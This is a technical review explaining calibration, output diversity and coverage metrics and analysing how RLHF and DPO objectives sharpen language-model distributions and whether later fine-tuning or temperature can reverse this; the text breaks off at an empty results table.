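# Whether later fine-tuning can restore the calibration and diversity lost in preference training

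## What calibration, diversity and coverage mean and how they are measured

Given a passage, a large language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software writes an answer by repeatedly drawing a token from those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield many different answers, some likely and some rare. Training on human preferences turns this text predictor into a helpful assistant, but it often leaves the assistant more confident than it is accurate and makes its answers less varied. Researchers have tried to undo both effects with further fine-tuning, by blending the weights from before and after preference training, and by editing the weights in other ways. How far they have succeeded depends on what they measured and what they counted as success.

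### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a base model only to predict text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes this step as density estimation, which means fitting a probability distribution to a sample. All later training is called post-training, and it produces the post-trained model that the public uses.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which minimises the ordinary next-token loss on example responses to prompts. Preference training follows and takes one of two forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's choices between responses, then train the language model to write responses that score highly on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). Given a pair of responses, it raises the probability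 of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, maximises a reward from a program that checks responses, for instance by testing whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct.

Olmo 3 is an open family of models (*Olmo 3*, 2025) trained with SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. Its developers released the model after each stage, so outsiders can see where a property was lost. They also released variants trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used these variants as a comparison.

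### Why next-token training favours calibration

The next-token loss, called cross-entropy, is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a passage in the training text continues with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 on that passage. At 0.9 the average loss rises to 0.76, because the loss is much higher each time the next word is "coffee". At 1.0 it is infinite. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, and statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule.

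The excess of 0.15 at a probability of 0.9 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the text's distribution to the model's. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that, in general, cross-entropy equals this divergence plus a constant that does not depend on the model. KL divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the two distributions here gives 0.12.

That covers single tokens, but a user cares about whole answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining can calibrate these too. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Its loss would fall if it shifted some probability away from its most likely answer whenever it was 70% confident. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining already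 makes any such adjustment that would lower the loss, at least where the adjustment is simple to learn. This assumption is plausible for short factual answers but weaker where a model must reason at length, because the model cannot tell at the outset which answer it will reach.

Kalai and colleagues reach a similar result with a shorter argument. They multiply the probability of every response above some threshold by a factor *s* and renormalise. The magnitude of the loss's slope at *s* = 1 equals the model's calibration error at that threshold, so a model with any error there could still lower its loss by rescaling. The argument covers only that threshold, and calibration there is a weaker property than calibration at every level of confidence.

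Neither argument applies to RLHF, DPO or RLVR, because their objectives are not proper scoring rules, though Nakkiran and colleagues note that their theory does not rule out a calibrated result. SFT keeps the cross-entropy loss, but this rewards matching the spread of the example responses, which may be narrow if they come from only one or two sources.

### Calibration and its error score

A model is calibrated if a fraction *p* of the answers it gives with confidence *p* are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) stresses that this is separate from accuracy. A model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong.

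The usual score is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts *N* answers into bins *B* by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In an invented example, a model's 100 answers are split into two bins by confidence. The high bin has 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.90, and 45 are right, so accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. The low bin has 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.60, and 26 are right, so accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The model is overconfident in the high bin and slightly underconfident in the low one, and the ECE uses absolute values so that these errors don't cancel. Comparing average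 confidence (0.78) with accuracy (0.71) over all 100 answers would let them partly cancel, giving a gap of only 0.07.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores are uninformative. If this model assigned a confidence of 0.71 to every answer, its ECE would drop to zero, but its confidence would no longer help identify errors. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. For these reasons, some evaluators prefer the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that takes the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Others report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC measures only ranking, so adding the same amount to every confidence leaves it unchanged, and a badly overconfident model can score well. Developers seldom publish these measures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense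 found no calibration figures in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

Evaluators can read a model's confidence from its token probabilities. This is simple for multiple-choice questions, where the probability of the letter "B" is the model's confidence in B. For open questions, the probability of a full response is the product of its token probabilities, so the probability of a single answer is split among different phrasings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

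Measuring confidence by agreement among repeated samples avoids the problem. Nakkiran and colleagues draw 50 responses to each question, use a second model to help group them by meaning, and take the largest group's share of the responses as the confidence. They sample at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged; lower temperatures sharpen them and higher ones flatten them.

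A model can also express confidence in words, as when it writes "I am 80% sure". Most users see only these statements, along with hedges and refusals. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated statements, or the reverse. A report that some method restored calibration therefore means little unless readers know which signal was measured.

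Agreement between samples can make a model look unreliable when a question has several correct answers. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) describe a model that answers correctly in 18 of 20 samples. When asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, it gives acetaminophen all 18 times, for a confidence of 0.9. When asked for any over-the-counter headache drug, it splits its 18 correct responses between acetaminophen and ibuprofen, and the confidence in acetaminophen is only 0.3, even though the model is just as accurate on this question.

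### Diversity and coverage

Whether variety is good depends on the task. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) treats it as a fault when a question has one right answer, such as the capital of France, because any other answer is wrong. A model that repeats itself is of little use for generating story ideas or synthetic data.

Output diversity is how much independent responses to the same prompt differ. One common measure is mean pairwise semantic distance. The evaluator converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the distance between all pairs of embeddings. A score of zero means every response has the same meaning.

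Other measures express diversity as an effective number of distinct answers. Friedman and Dieng borrowed the idea from ecology for *The Vendi Score* (2022). Their score starts from a table of similarities between *n* responses, divides it by *n*, and takes the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues λ:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Bigr)$$

It runs from 1, when all responses are identical, to *n*, when all are fully dissimilar (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026). *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) instead uses the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses coincide. Its inverse is also an effective number. The invented sets below, in which any two responses are either identical or wholly different, compare the measures.

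| Ten responses to one prompt | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score | Inverse collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nine the same, one different | 0.20 | 1.38 | 1.22 |
| Two answers, five times each | 0.56 | 2 | 2 |
| All different | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Calibration, diversity and coverage all depend on which outputs are counted as different. The number of distinct words and phrases can stay level while the content narrows, as Karouzos and colleagues found in Olmo 3. A model can also spread its probability more widely over the first token while its finished texts become less varied, as *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports for some Llama models.

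Errors also add variety, but that variety is not worth restoring. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) counts variety as diversity only if it broadens the range of valid, useful outputs. Karouzos and colleagues measure semantic distance among all responses and among only the correct ones, which distinguishes the removal of mistakes from a narrower range of correct answers.

Distributional coverage is how much of the range of valid answers a model produces with usable probability. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) measures it by drawing 100 responses to a prompt and recording the percentage that are valid, the percentage of those that are unique, and the number of distinct valid answers, called the yield. Suppose one model gives 95 valid responses, 6 of them distinct, and another gives 40, 25 of them distinct. Their yields are 6 and 25, and the second model is the better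 source of ideas if someone can filter out the invalid responses. The paper also uses "coverage" for the total probability a model assigns to valid answers. In that sense, a model that always gives the same correct answer has full coverage, even though its yield is only 1.

A model can be well calibrated and have almost no diversity. For example, a model's confidence could match its accuracy at every level on trivia questions with single answers, giving an ECE of zero. Asked 100 times to name a mammal, the same model might reply "elephant" 97 times, "dog" twice and "whale" once, for a yield of 3 and an effective number of answers of 1.06. Including this prompt in the calibration test would not reveal the problem, because a confidence of 0.97 in an answer that is always right leaves a gap of just 0.03. If a second model spread its replies evenly over 50 mammals, agreement among its samples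 would give a confidence of 0.02 in each answer. Every answer would still be right, so the gap would be 0.98. By that measure, a method that restored diversity would appear to have badly damaged calibration.

### Distance from a target

Sometimes there is a correct amount of variety. Distributional alignment is how closely a model's answer probabilities match a named target, such as a population's survey answers. The usual yardstick is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities:

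$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$$

Total variation distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) quotes a survey question on whether the US federal government should spend more on education. Of those asked, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% important but not a top priority, and 8.2% a lower priority, while 3.9% said it should not be done. A model that always picks "top priority", the most popular answer, is still 0.46 away from the public's distribution. A model that gives the four answers 45%, 35%, 12% and 8% of the time is 0.09 away.

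Evaluators often have to estimate this distance from a limited number of draws, and a small sample from the right distribution will not match it exactly. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) reports the size of that error for 30 draws from the true distribution. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, subtract the distance that a perfect sampler would show. Some researchers use other measures. Jo prefers Wasserstein distance where the options have an order, because a shift from "top priority" to "should not be done" increases it more than a shift to the neighbouring option. Sorensen and colleagues use Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence.

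Compared with a target distribution, a model's responses can also be too varied. Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by the target's. A ratio above 1 means mode collapse, the concentration of probability on a few responses when many are valid, and a ratio below 1 means over-dispersion.

### Three meanings of "restored"

A claim that a method restores what preference training removed can mean that a score improved, that the model now matches a chosen target, or that its distribution has returned to the base model's. Even on a trivial prompt, one of these can be true without the others.

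Suppose a base model, prompted for a day of the week, outputs Monday 40% of the time, Friday 20%, and each other day 8%. After preference training, it outputs Wednesday every time. A developer then fine-tunes it to produce all seven days equally often. This improves the effective number of answers from 1 to 7 and matches the uniform target exactly, but the total variation distance from the base model is still 0.31. A different fine-tune might produce Tuesday 40% of the time, Sunday 20%, and each other day 8%. Its effective number of answers would be 4.3, the same as the base model's, but its total variation distance from the base model would be 0.44.

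A better score is the weakest of the three claims and sometimes means nothing, as the constant confidence of 0.71 showed. Matching a target is a stronger claim. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the collision probabilities of target and model differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from one to the other, so a divergence of 0.01 limits the difference to 0.1. A close match to the target therefore ensures that diversity is about right, but having the right amount of diversity is no evidence of a match, as the Tuesday model showed.

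A return to the base model's distribution is the hardest kind of restoration to establish, because it would have to hold on prompts that were not part of the fine-tuning. It may also be undesirable. Base models continue text and do not reliably answer questions. Those that Sorensen and colleagues tested gave valid responses less than 20% of the time when the prompt contained only a description of the task. Most developers want the base model's spread over good answers without its spread over bad ones, so their target differs from the base distribution.

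### Path dependence

If later fine-tuning does not fully restore calibration or diversity, the cause may be the fine-tuning itself or the model's earlier training. The second case is path dependence, in which the final model depends on the order or history of its training as well as on the last data and objective. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an Alignment Forum post, defines the term more broadly, as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training, and includes differences between runs that vary only in their random seed.

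The order of post-training stages can be expected to have some effect on the final model. SFT uses a fixed set of responses, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on responses it has just written, so an earlier stage changes the data that a later reinforcement learning stage uses. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) expresses this order dependence schematically. If *U*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub> are two training stages and π is a model, then in general *U*<sub>B</sub>(*U*<sub>A</sub>(π)) ≠ *U*<sub>A</sub>(*U*<sub>B</sub>(π)).

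Researchers can test for path dependence by applying the same later training to models with different histories. Measuring one model before and after training doesn't show where another history would have led. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of one partly trained base model and gave each a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining. All six then went through identical SFT and identical preference training. The copies behaved almost alike after SFT, and the researchers measured how much each changed during preference training, so that differences already present after SFT would not be mistaken for a lasting effect.

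*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) compares two routes to the same final DPO setting, one direct and one through a different setting, with five random seeds for each. The indirect route takes twice as many training steps, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the earlier setting from the effect of extra training.

One way to test whether fine-tuning can restore lost calibration and diversity is to give the same fine-tuning to a base model and to its post-trained version, then compare their results on the same prompts. A remaining difference would show that the earlier post-training still matters after that amount of fine-tuning, but not that the post-trained model could never catch up. Cross-entropy on a given dataset has the same minimum wherever training starts, so more data or more steps may close the gap. Only a series of longer runs can show whether recovery is slow or has stopped.

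## What the preference-training objective implies about loss and reversal

RLHF balances high reward against closeness to the reference, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. For a given prompt, it maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where π(*y*) is the model's probability of response *y*, *r*(*y*) is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which shows how much variety a perfectly trained model would lose and whether anyone could work back to the original probabilities.

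### The optimum

Writing *r*(*y*) as β log exp(*r*(*y*)/β) brings both terms under one logarithm and gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

*Z* is the constant that makes the new probabilities sum to 1 and does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so *J* is highest when π equals π\*. Each response's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that DPO has the same optimum in the ideal case because it treats β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) as the reward.

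Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and β is 0.25.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 54.6 | 27.3 | 0.919 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 0.075 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.007 |

The effective number of responses (the inverse collision probability) falls from 2.6 to 1.2. At a β of 1, the optimal probabilities would be 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and with no penalty A would have a probability of 1. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so a β of 0.1 is effectively a weaker penalty in a project whose rewards span a wider range.

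### Running the formula backwards

On paper, all of this loss is reversible. Dividing the optimum's probabilities by exp(reward/β) gives 0.0168, 0.0101 and 0.0067, and rescaling these to sum to 1 returns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Because exp(reward/β) is never zero, every response that was possible under the reference keeps some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this property and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But the proof rules out only probabilities of exactly zero, so it allows drops as large as C's, from one response in five to about one in 150.

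Even a perfect inversion of preference training would only recover the reference model. In standard RLHF, that is the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so any diversity lost during SFT would still be missing.

The inversion also requires a reward for every response, and outsiders often lack the reward model. They could calculate the rewards, all shifted by the same amount, as β log(π\*/π<sub>ref</sub>), which here gives 0.15, −0.35 and −0.85, but only if they already had the reference model that the inversion is meant to reconstruct. Guessing the rewards is risky because the exponential magnifies errors. An error of 0.1 in C's reward changes its recovered weight by a factor of 1.5 when β is 0.25, and by a factor of 7.4 when β is 0.05.

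Real training runs also rarely reach the optimum. In the example, *J* is 0.848 at the optimum, 0.650 for the reference model, and 0.827 for a model that always answers A. Collapsing onto A therefore achieves almost 90% of the possible gain, and restoring B and C would add only 0.021. Applying the inversion to the collapsed model gives a model that still always answers A.

Estimating the probabilities from samples makes the original distribution harder to recover. About half of all 100-draw samples from the optimum contain no C. C's original share was 0.2, but someone who knew the rewards exactly and estimated the probabilities from 100 draws would put it at zero if C never appeared, about 0.28 if it appeared once, and about 0.43 if it appeared twice. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of C's frequency would take about 15,000 draws. A researcher with access to the weights can compute the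 probability of any given response exactly, but must first know which responses to look up.

A model's own samples are therefore poor training data for recovering what preference training removed. Skobelev and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated training on model-generated data removed the tails of the original distribution.

### Small reward gaps and ties

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the optimum itself often lacks diversity, in which case better optimisation would not help. They compare the probabilities of two responses, which removes *Z*:

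$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If two responses are equally likely under the reference, their relative likelihood after training depends exponentially on the difference in their rewards. With a gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, a value described as common, the higher-scoring response becomes more than 10<sup>43</sup> times as likely as the other. Both might be good jokes whose rewards differ only because of noise in the reward model. The formula is still invertible, but nobody could draw enough samples to see the lower-scoring joke.

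If the rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and the ratio stays the same as in the reference for any β. This is usually the case in RLVR, where every correct answer earns the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues count it as a failure too, because they want all high-reward responses to have high probability, and a correct answer that started out rare remains rare relative to the others. But the correct answers are no less varied than they were in the reference. If a model trained with this penalty gives a narrower range of equally rewarded answers than its reference did, something other than the optimum caused the narrowing.

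Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adjusts the rewards of all sufficiently good responses so that they are equally likely at the optimum. If A and B both count as good in the example, MARA raises B's reward from 0.5 to 1.13, and the optimal probabilities become 0.498, 0.498 and 0.004. This gives training a new target rather than returning the model to the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on creative prompts with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. With the usual penalty, MARA gave an average of 4.14 functionally distinct responses, compared with 3.88 for the same kind of training without it and 4.01 for the starting model. These differences are within sampling error. Semantic diversity was 0.220 at the start, 0.192 after training without MARA and 0.186 with it, so MARA recovered none of the lost diversity by that measure.

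Some researchers instead blame the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty, KL(π‖π<sub>ref</sub>), is the reverse form, which has a reputation for concentrating on a few modes. *The Choice of Divergence* recommends alternatives such as the forward form, KL(π<sub>ref</sub>‖π), to preserve a model's broad coverage of solutions. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction matters less than β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. They show that the forward penalty has a different optimum, βπ<sub>ref</sub>/(Λ − *r*), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

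For the three responses above, that formula gives 0.84, 0.12 and 0.04. At a β of 0.001, either penalty puts more than 99.9% of the probability on A, which supports GX-Chen and colleagues. But the penalty's direction can still affect whether a lost answer is recoverable by sampling. C would keep a probability of about 0.0002 under the forward penalty, enough to turn up in a few thousand samples, but less than 10<sup>−400</sup> under the reverse one, so it would practically never appear.

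### Preference collapse

When people disagree, the result of RLHF depends on the reference model as well as the rewards. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from the premise that if 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, a model should favour apples 70% of the time. At a β of 1, the RLHF optimum multiplies the odds implied by people's choices by the odds in the reference model. If people prefer apples 70 to 30 and the reference favours them 80 to 20, the optimum favours apples 90 to 10. If the reference instead favours oranges 70 to 30, the optimum is an even split. If the reference gives oranges 99%, apples end up with only 2%, even though most people prefer them.

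Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. It occurs even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Replacing KL with another measure from the same family, the *f*-divergences, does not remove it. Stopping training early reduces the bias, but the target remains skewed.

Their evidence that reference models are so lopsided is that, in most pairs of responses sampled from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one response was far more probable than the other. They suspect length is responsible, since a response's probability shrinks with every added token. The result therefore concerns particular wordings, and the same reference model could be much more balanced between opinions.

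A β below 1 adds a separate distortion by raising the odds from people's choices to the power 1/β. At 0.25, even a neutral reference turns 70 to 30 into 97 to 3. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard RLHF and DPO can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude when groups of people disagree. It traces the effect to the two jobs that the KL penalty does:

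$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=H(\pi)+\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

The first term is the model's entropy, which favours variety. The second favours responses that are likely under the reference. The paper's method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the first term a weight *a* and the second a separate weight *b*. The optimum is then proportional to π<sub>ref</sub><sup>*b*/*a*</sup> exp(*r*/*a*), so making *a* larger than *b* flattens the reference's probabilities.

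Xiao and colleagues keep the entropy term and drop the reference term, so the optimum matches people's proportions exactly. But the reference term also steers the model away from meaningless text, so in practice they drop it only for responses above a threshold probability. On Llama-2-7B, with β = 1, this reduced the divergence between the model and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. But the responses also became less varied, with their entropy falling from 1.05 to 0.79.

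Preference collapse may also affect calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model trained to favour one response in each pair goes on to favour one option in multiple-choice questions, whether or not it is correct. The optimum formula does not imply this on its own, because it applies to each prompt separately. Whether this happens depends on how training generalises to prompts outside the preference data.

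### Typicality bias

Preference data can also sharpen a model's distribution if people prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper best known for a prompt that recovers some variety, call this typicality bias. They model the reward as true quality plus a multiple α of the log reference probability, leaving aside a noise term that cancels:

$$r(y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

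Substituting this into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among responses of equal true quality, the optimal policy's probabilities are the reference model's probabilities raised to the power γ and renormalized. If γ is 3, reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Without the bias, they would not change.

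To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses with matching correctness scores from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. They compared the responses' helpfulness ratings with their average log probability per token under two base models. The estimates of α were 0.57 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 for GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. For each standard deviation by which one response was more typical than the other, its odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 42% to 47%. Across four other preference datasets and five base models, the preferred response was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

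This is good evidence that preferred text tends to be typical, but weaker evidence of a bias, because typical text may also be clearer, and matching responses on correctness doesn't control for clarity. One of the four additional datasets, UltraFeedback, contains judgements from GPT-4, not people.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the estimates of α use the average per token while the formula uses the total for the whole response. For a 100-token response, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.1, this makes γ about 1.06, whereas using 0.57 in the formula would give 6.7. With β at 0.001, the corrected γ would be 6.7. Typicality bias could therefore be trivial or severe, depending on the strength of the penalty.

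Sharpening would cause overconfidence as well as a loss of variety. Suppose a calibrated base model gives the more likely answer to a two-option question a probability of 0.6. Sharpening with γ = 3 raises this to 0.77, but doesn't change which answer is more likely, so that answer is still right on only 60% of such questions.

### Why a higher temperature does not undo sharpening

Pure sharpening is easy to reverse in theory. A temperature of *T* raises probabilities to the power 1/*T* and rescales them, so setting *T* to γ would recover the reference model's probabilities without requiring the rewards. This works only among responses of equal true quality, because temperature doesn't change which of two responses is more likely. The temperature must also apply to whole responses, but ordinary software applies it to one token at a time.

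Suppose half of a base model's jokes are a single stock joke that starts with "Why". The other half start with "My" and continue in ten equally likely ways. The stock joke has a probability of 0.5 and each of the others 0.05. Sharpening with a γ of 2 squares these probabilities and rescales them, which raises the stock joke to 0.91 and lowers each of the others to 0.009. A whole-response temperature of 2 would take square roots and rescale again, restoring the original probabilities.

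A token-level temperature of 2 reduces the odds in favour of "Why" as the opening word from 10:1 to 3.2:1. It has no effect on the ten continuations of "My", which are already equally likely. The stock joke still makes up 76% of the output. No finite temperature can make the two opening words equally likely again, and a very high one would fill the rest of the text with nonsense.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proved that token-level temperature does not in general produce a power of the whole-response distribution. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the two agree exactly when the constants used to rescale the probabilities at each token have the same product for every response. In the joke example, the constant for the second step is 1 after "Why" and 3.2 after "My". *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) expresses the difference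 as a correction to each token's probability that depends on everything that could follow it. These papers aim to sharpen models, but the same algebra applies to flattening.

The correction disappears at the last token of a response, so token-level temperature is exact for a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer. A temperature of 3 would bring the overconfident 0.77 back to 0.6. Lost calibration on such questions is therefore easier to repair than lost variety in longer text, at least when the loss is pure sharpening.

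### Losses beyond the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues' formula does not fully explain the loss of diversity in one of their experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for each. The formula predicts that the two numbers keep the ratio they had in the reference model. But across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs without MARA ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which was more likely under the base model. A very uneven starting ratio could account for the runs that settled on 1, but not for any that settled on 2.

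Chance early in training is a likely cause. RL trains a model on its own samples, so a number that happens to appear more often in the first batches receives more reinforcement and then appears more often still. A related explanation, from Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, is that RL implicitly minimises a reverse KL divergence to its target, which leads a model to concentrate on some of the target's likely regions and neglect others. Standard RLHF does minimise this divergence, as the derivation of the optimum shows. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible model would still match the target if training ran to the optimum. The neglect therefore matters when training falls short of the optimum. The small gain of 0.021 for restoring B and C in the earlier example suggests that this can easily happen.

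More preference data would reduce random errors in the reward model, which matter a great deal when β is small. But Skobelev and colleagues note that losses created by the objective persist however much data developers collect. Typicality bias would persist too, because more ratings from the same people would reproduce it.

Later fine-tuning does not have to invert the formula. SFT on responses from another source does not require knowing the original rewards, and the new data can include answers that the model itself almost never samples. But SFT trains the model toward the distribution of the new data, which equals the base model's only if the responses came from the base model.

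## Calibration before and after post-training

If preference training sharpens a model's probabilities, its confidence should rise without a matching rise in accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the best-known evidence of this in two reliability diagrams, which plot how often answers are right against the model's confidence in them. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the base GPT-4 model stayed close to the diagonal, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after post-training.

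That second figure looks small compared with those in later studies, partly because OpenAI binned the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one. Suppose a model is right on 80% of four-option questions and always gives its choice a probability of 1. Its ECE is 0.20 over the chosen answers alone but 0.10 over all the options, because most of the options it gives a probability of 0 are wrong.

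A year earlier, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) had reported similar overconfidence in Anthropic's models. The larger base models, of up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated when the prompt listed lettered options and asked for a letter, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. The versions trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, though a single temperature setting of 2.5 largely corrected this on several tests. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort a model's probabilities in ways that temperature could not fix.

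Later tests gave mixed results. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports that RLHF generally worsened both the expected calibration error of Llama-70B's token probabilities and how well those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on US medical licensing questions, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with similar confidence were right only 55% of the time. Calibration can therefore differ greatly between two models from the same company, but the comparison includes neither model's base version, so it can't show what post-training did to either.

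### What a single temperature can repair

On a two-option question, a temperature of 2.5 lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.76, or from 0.99 to 0.86, but doesn't change which answer the model chooses.

Temperature scaling works well when a model is overconfident to the same degree everywhere. On a test with equal numbers of two-option history and law questions, a model might give every answer a confidence of 0.95 but get 90% of the history questions and only 60% of the law questions right. A temperature of about 2.7 lowers every confidence to 0.75, which matches the overall accuracy, so the ECE for the whole test falls to zero. But the model is now underconfident by 0.15 in history and still overconfident by 0.15 in law, and no single temperature can fix both.

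*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for restoring calibration lost in preference training. The method is fitted on an ordinary SFT dataset and predicts a separate temperature for each token from that token's features. It improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks, which suggests that RLHF does not distort all of a model's probabilities equally.

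For open questions, a higher temperature also changes the answers themselves. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, measured how well the spread of GPT-3.5's sampled answers predicted its mistakes. Raising the temperature made the spread a better predictor but lowered the accuracy of the answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that models preferred phrases expressing certainty to phrases expressing doubt even at the maximum temperature.

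### Recent pairs of base and post-trained models

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared base models with their released post-trained versions before testing merging as a remedy. It used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question; GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; and BBH, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell below gives the base model's figure, then the post-trained model's.

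| Model | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro ECE | GPQA ECE | BBH ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
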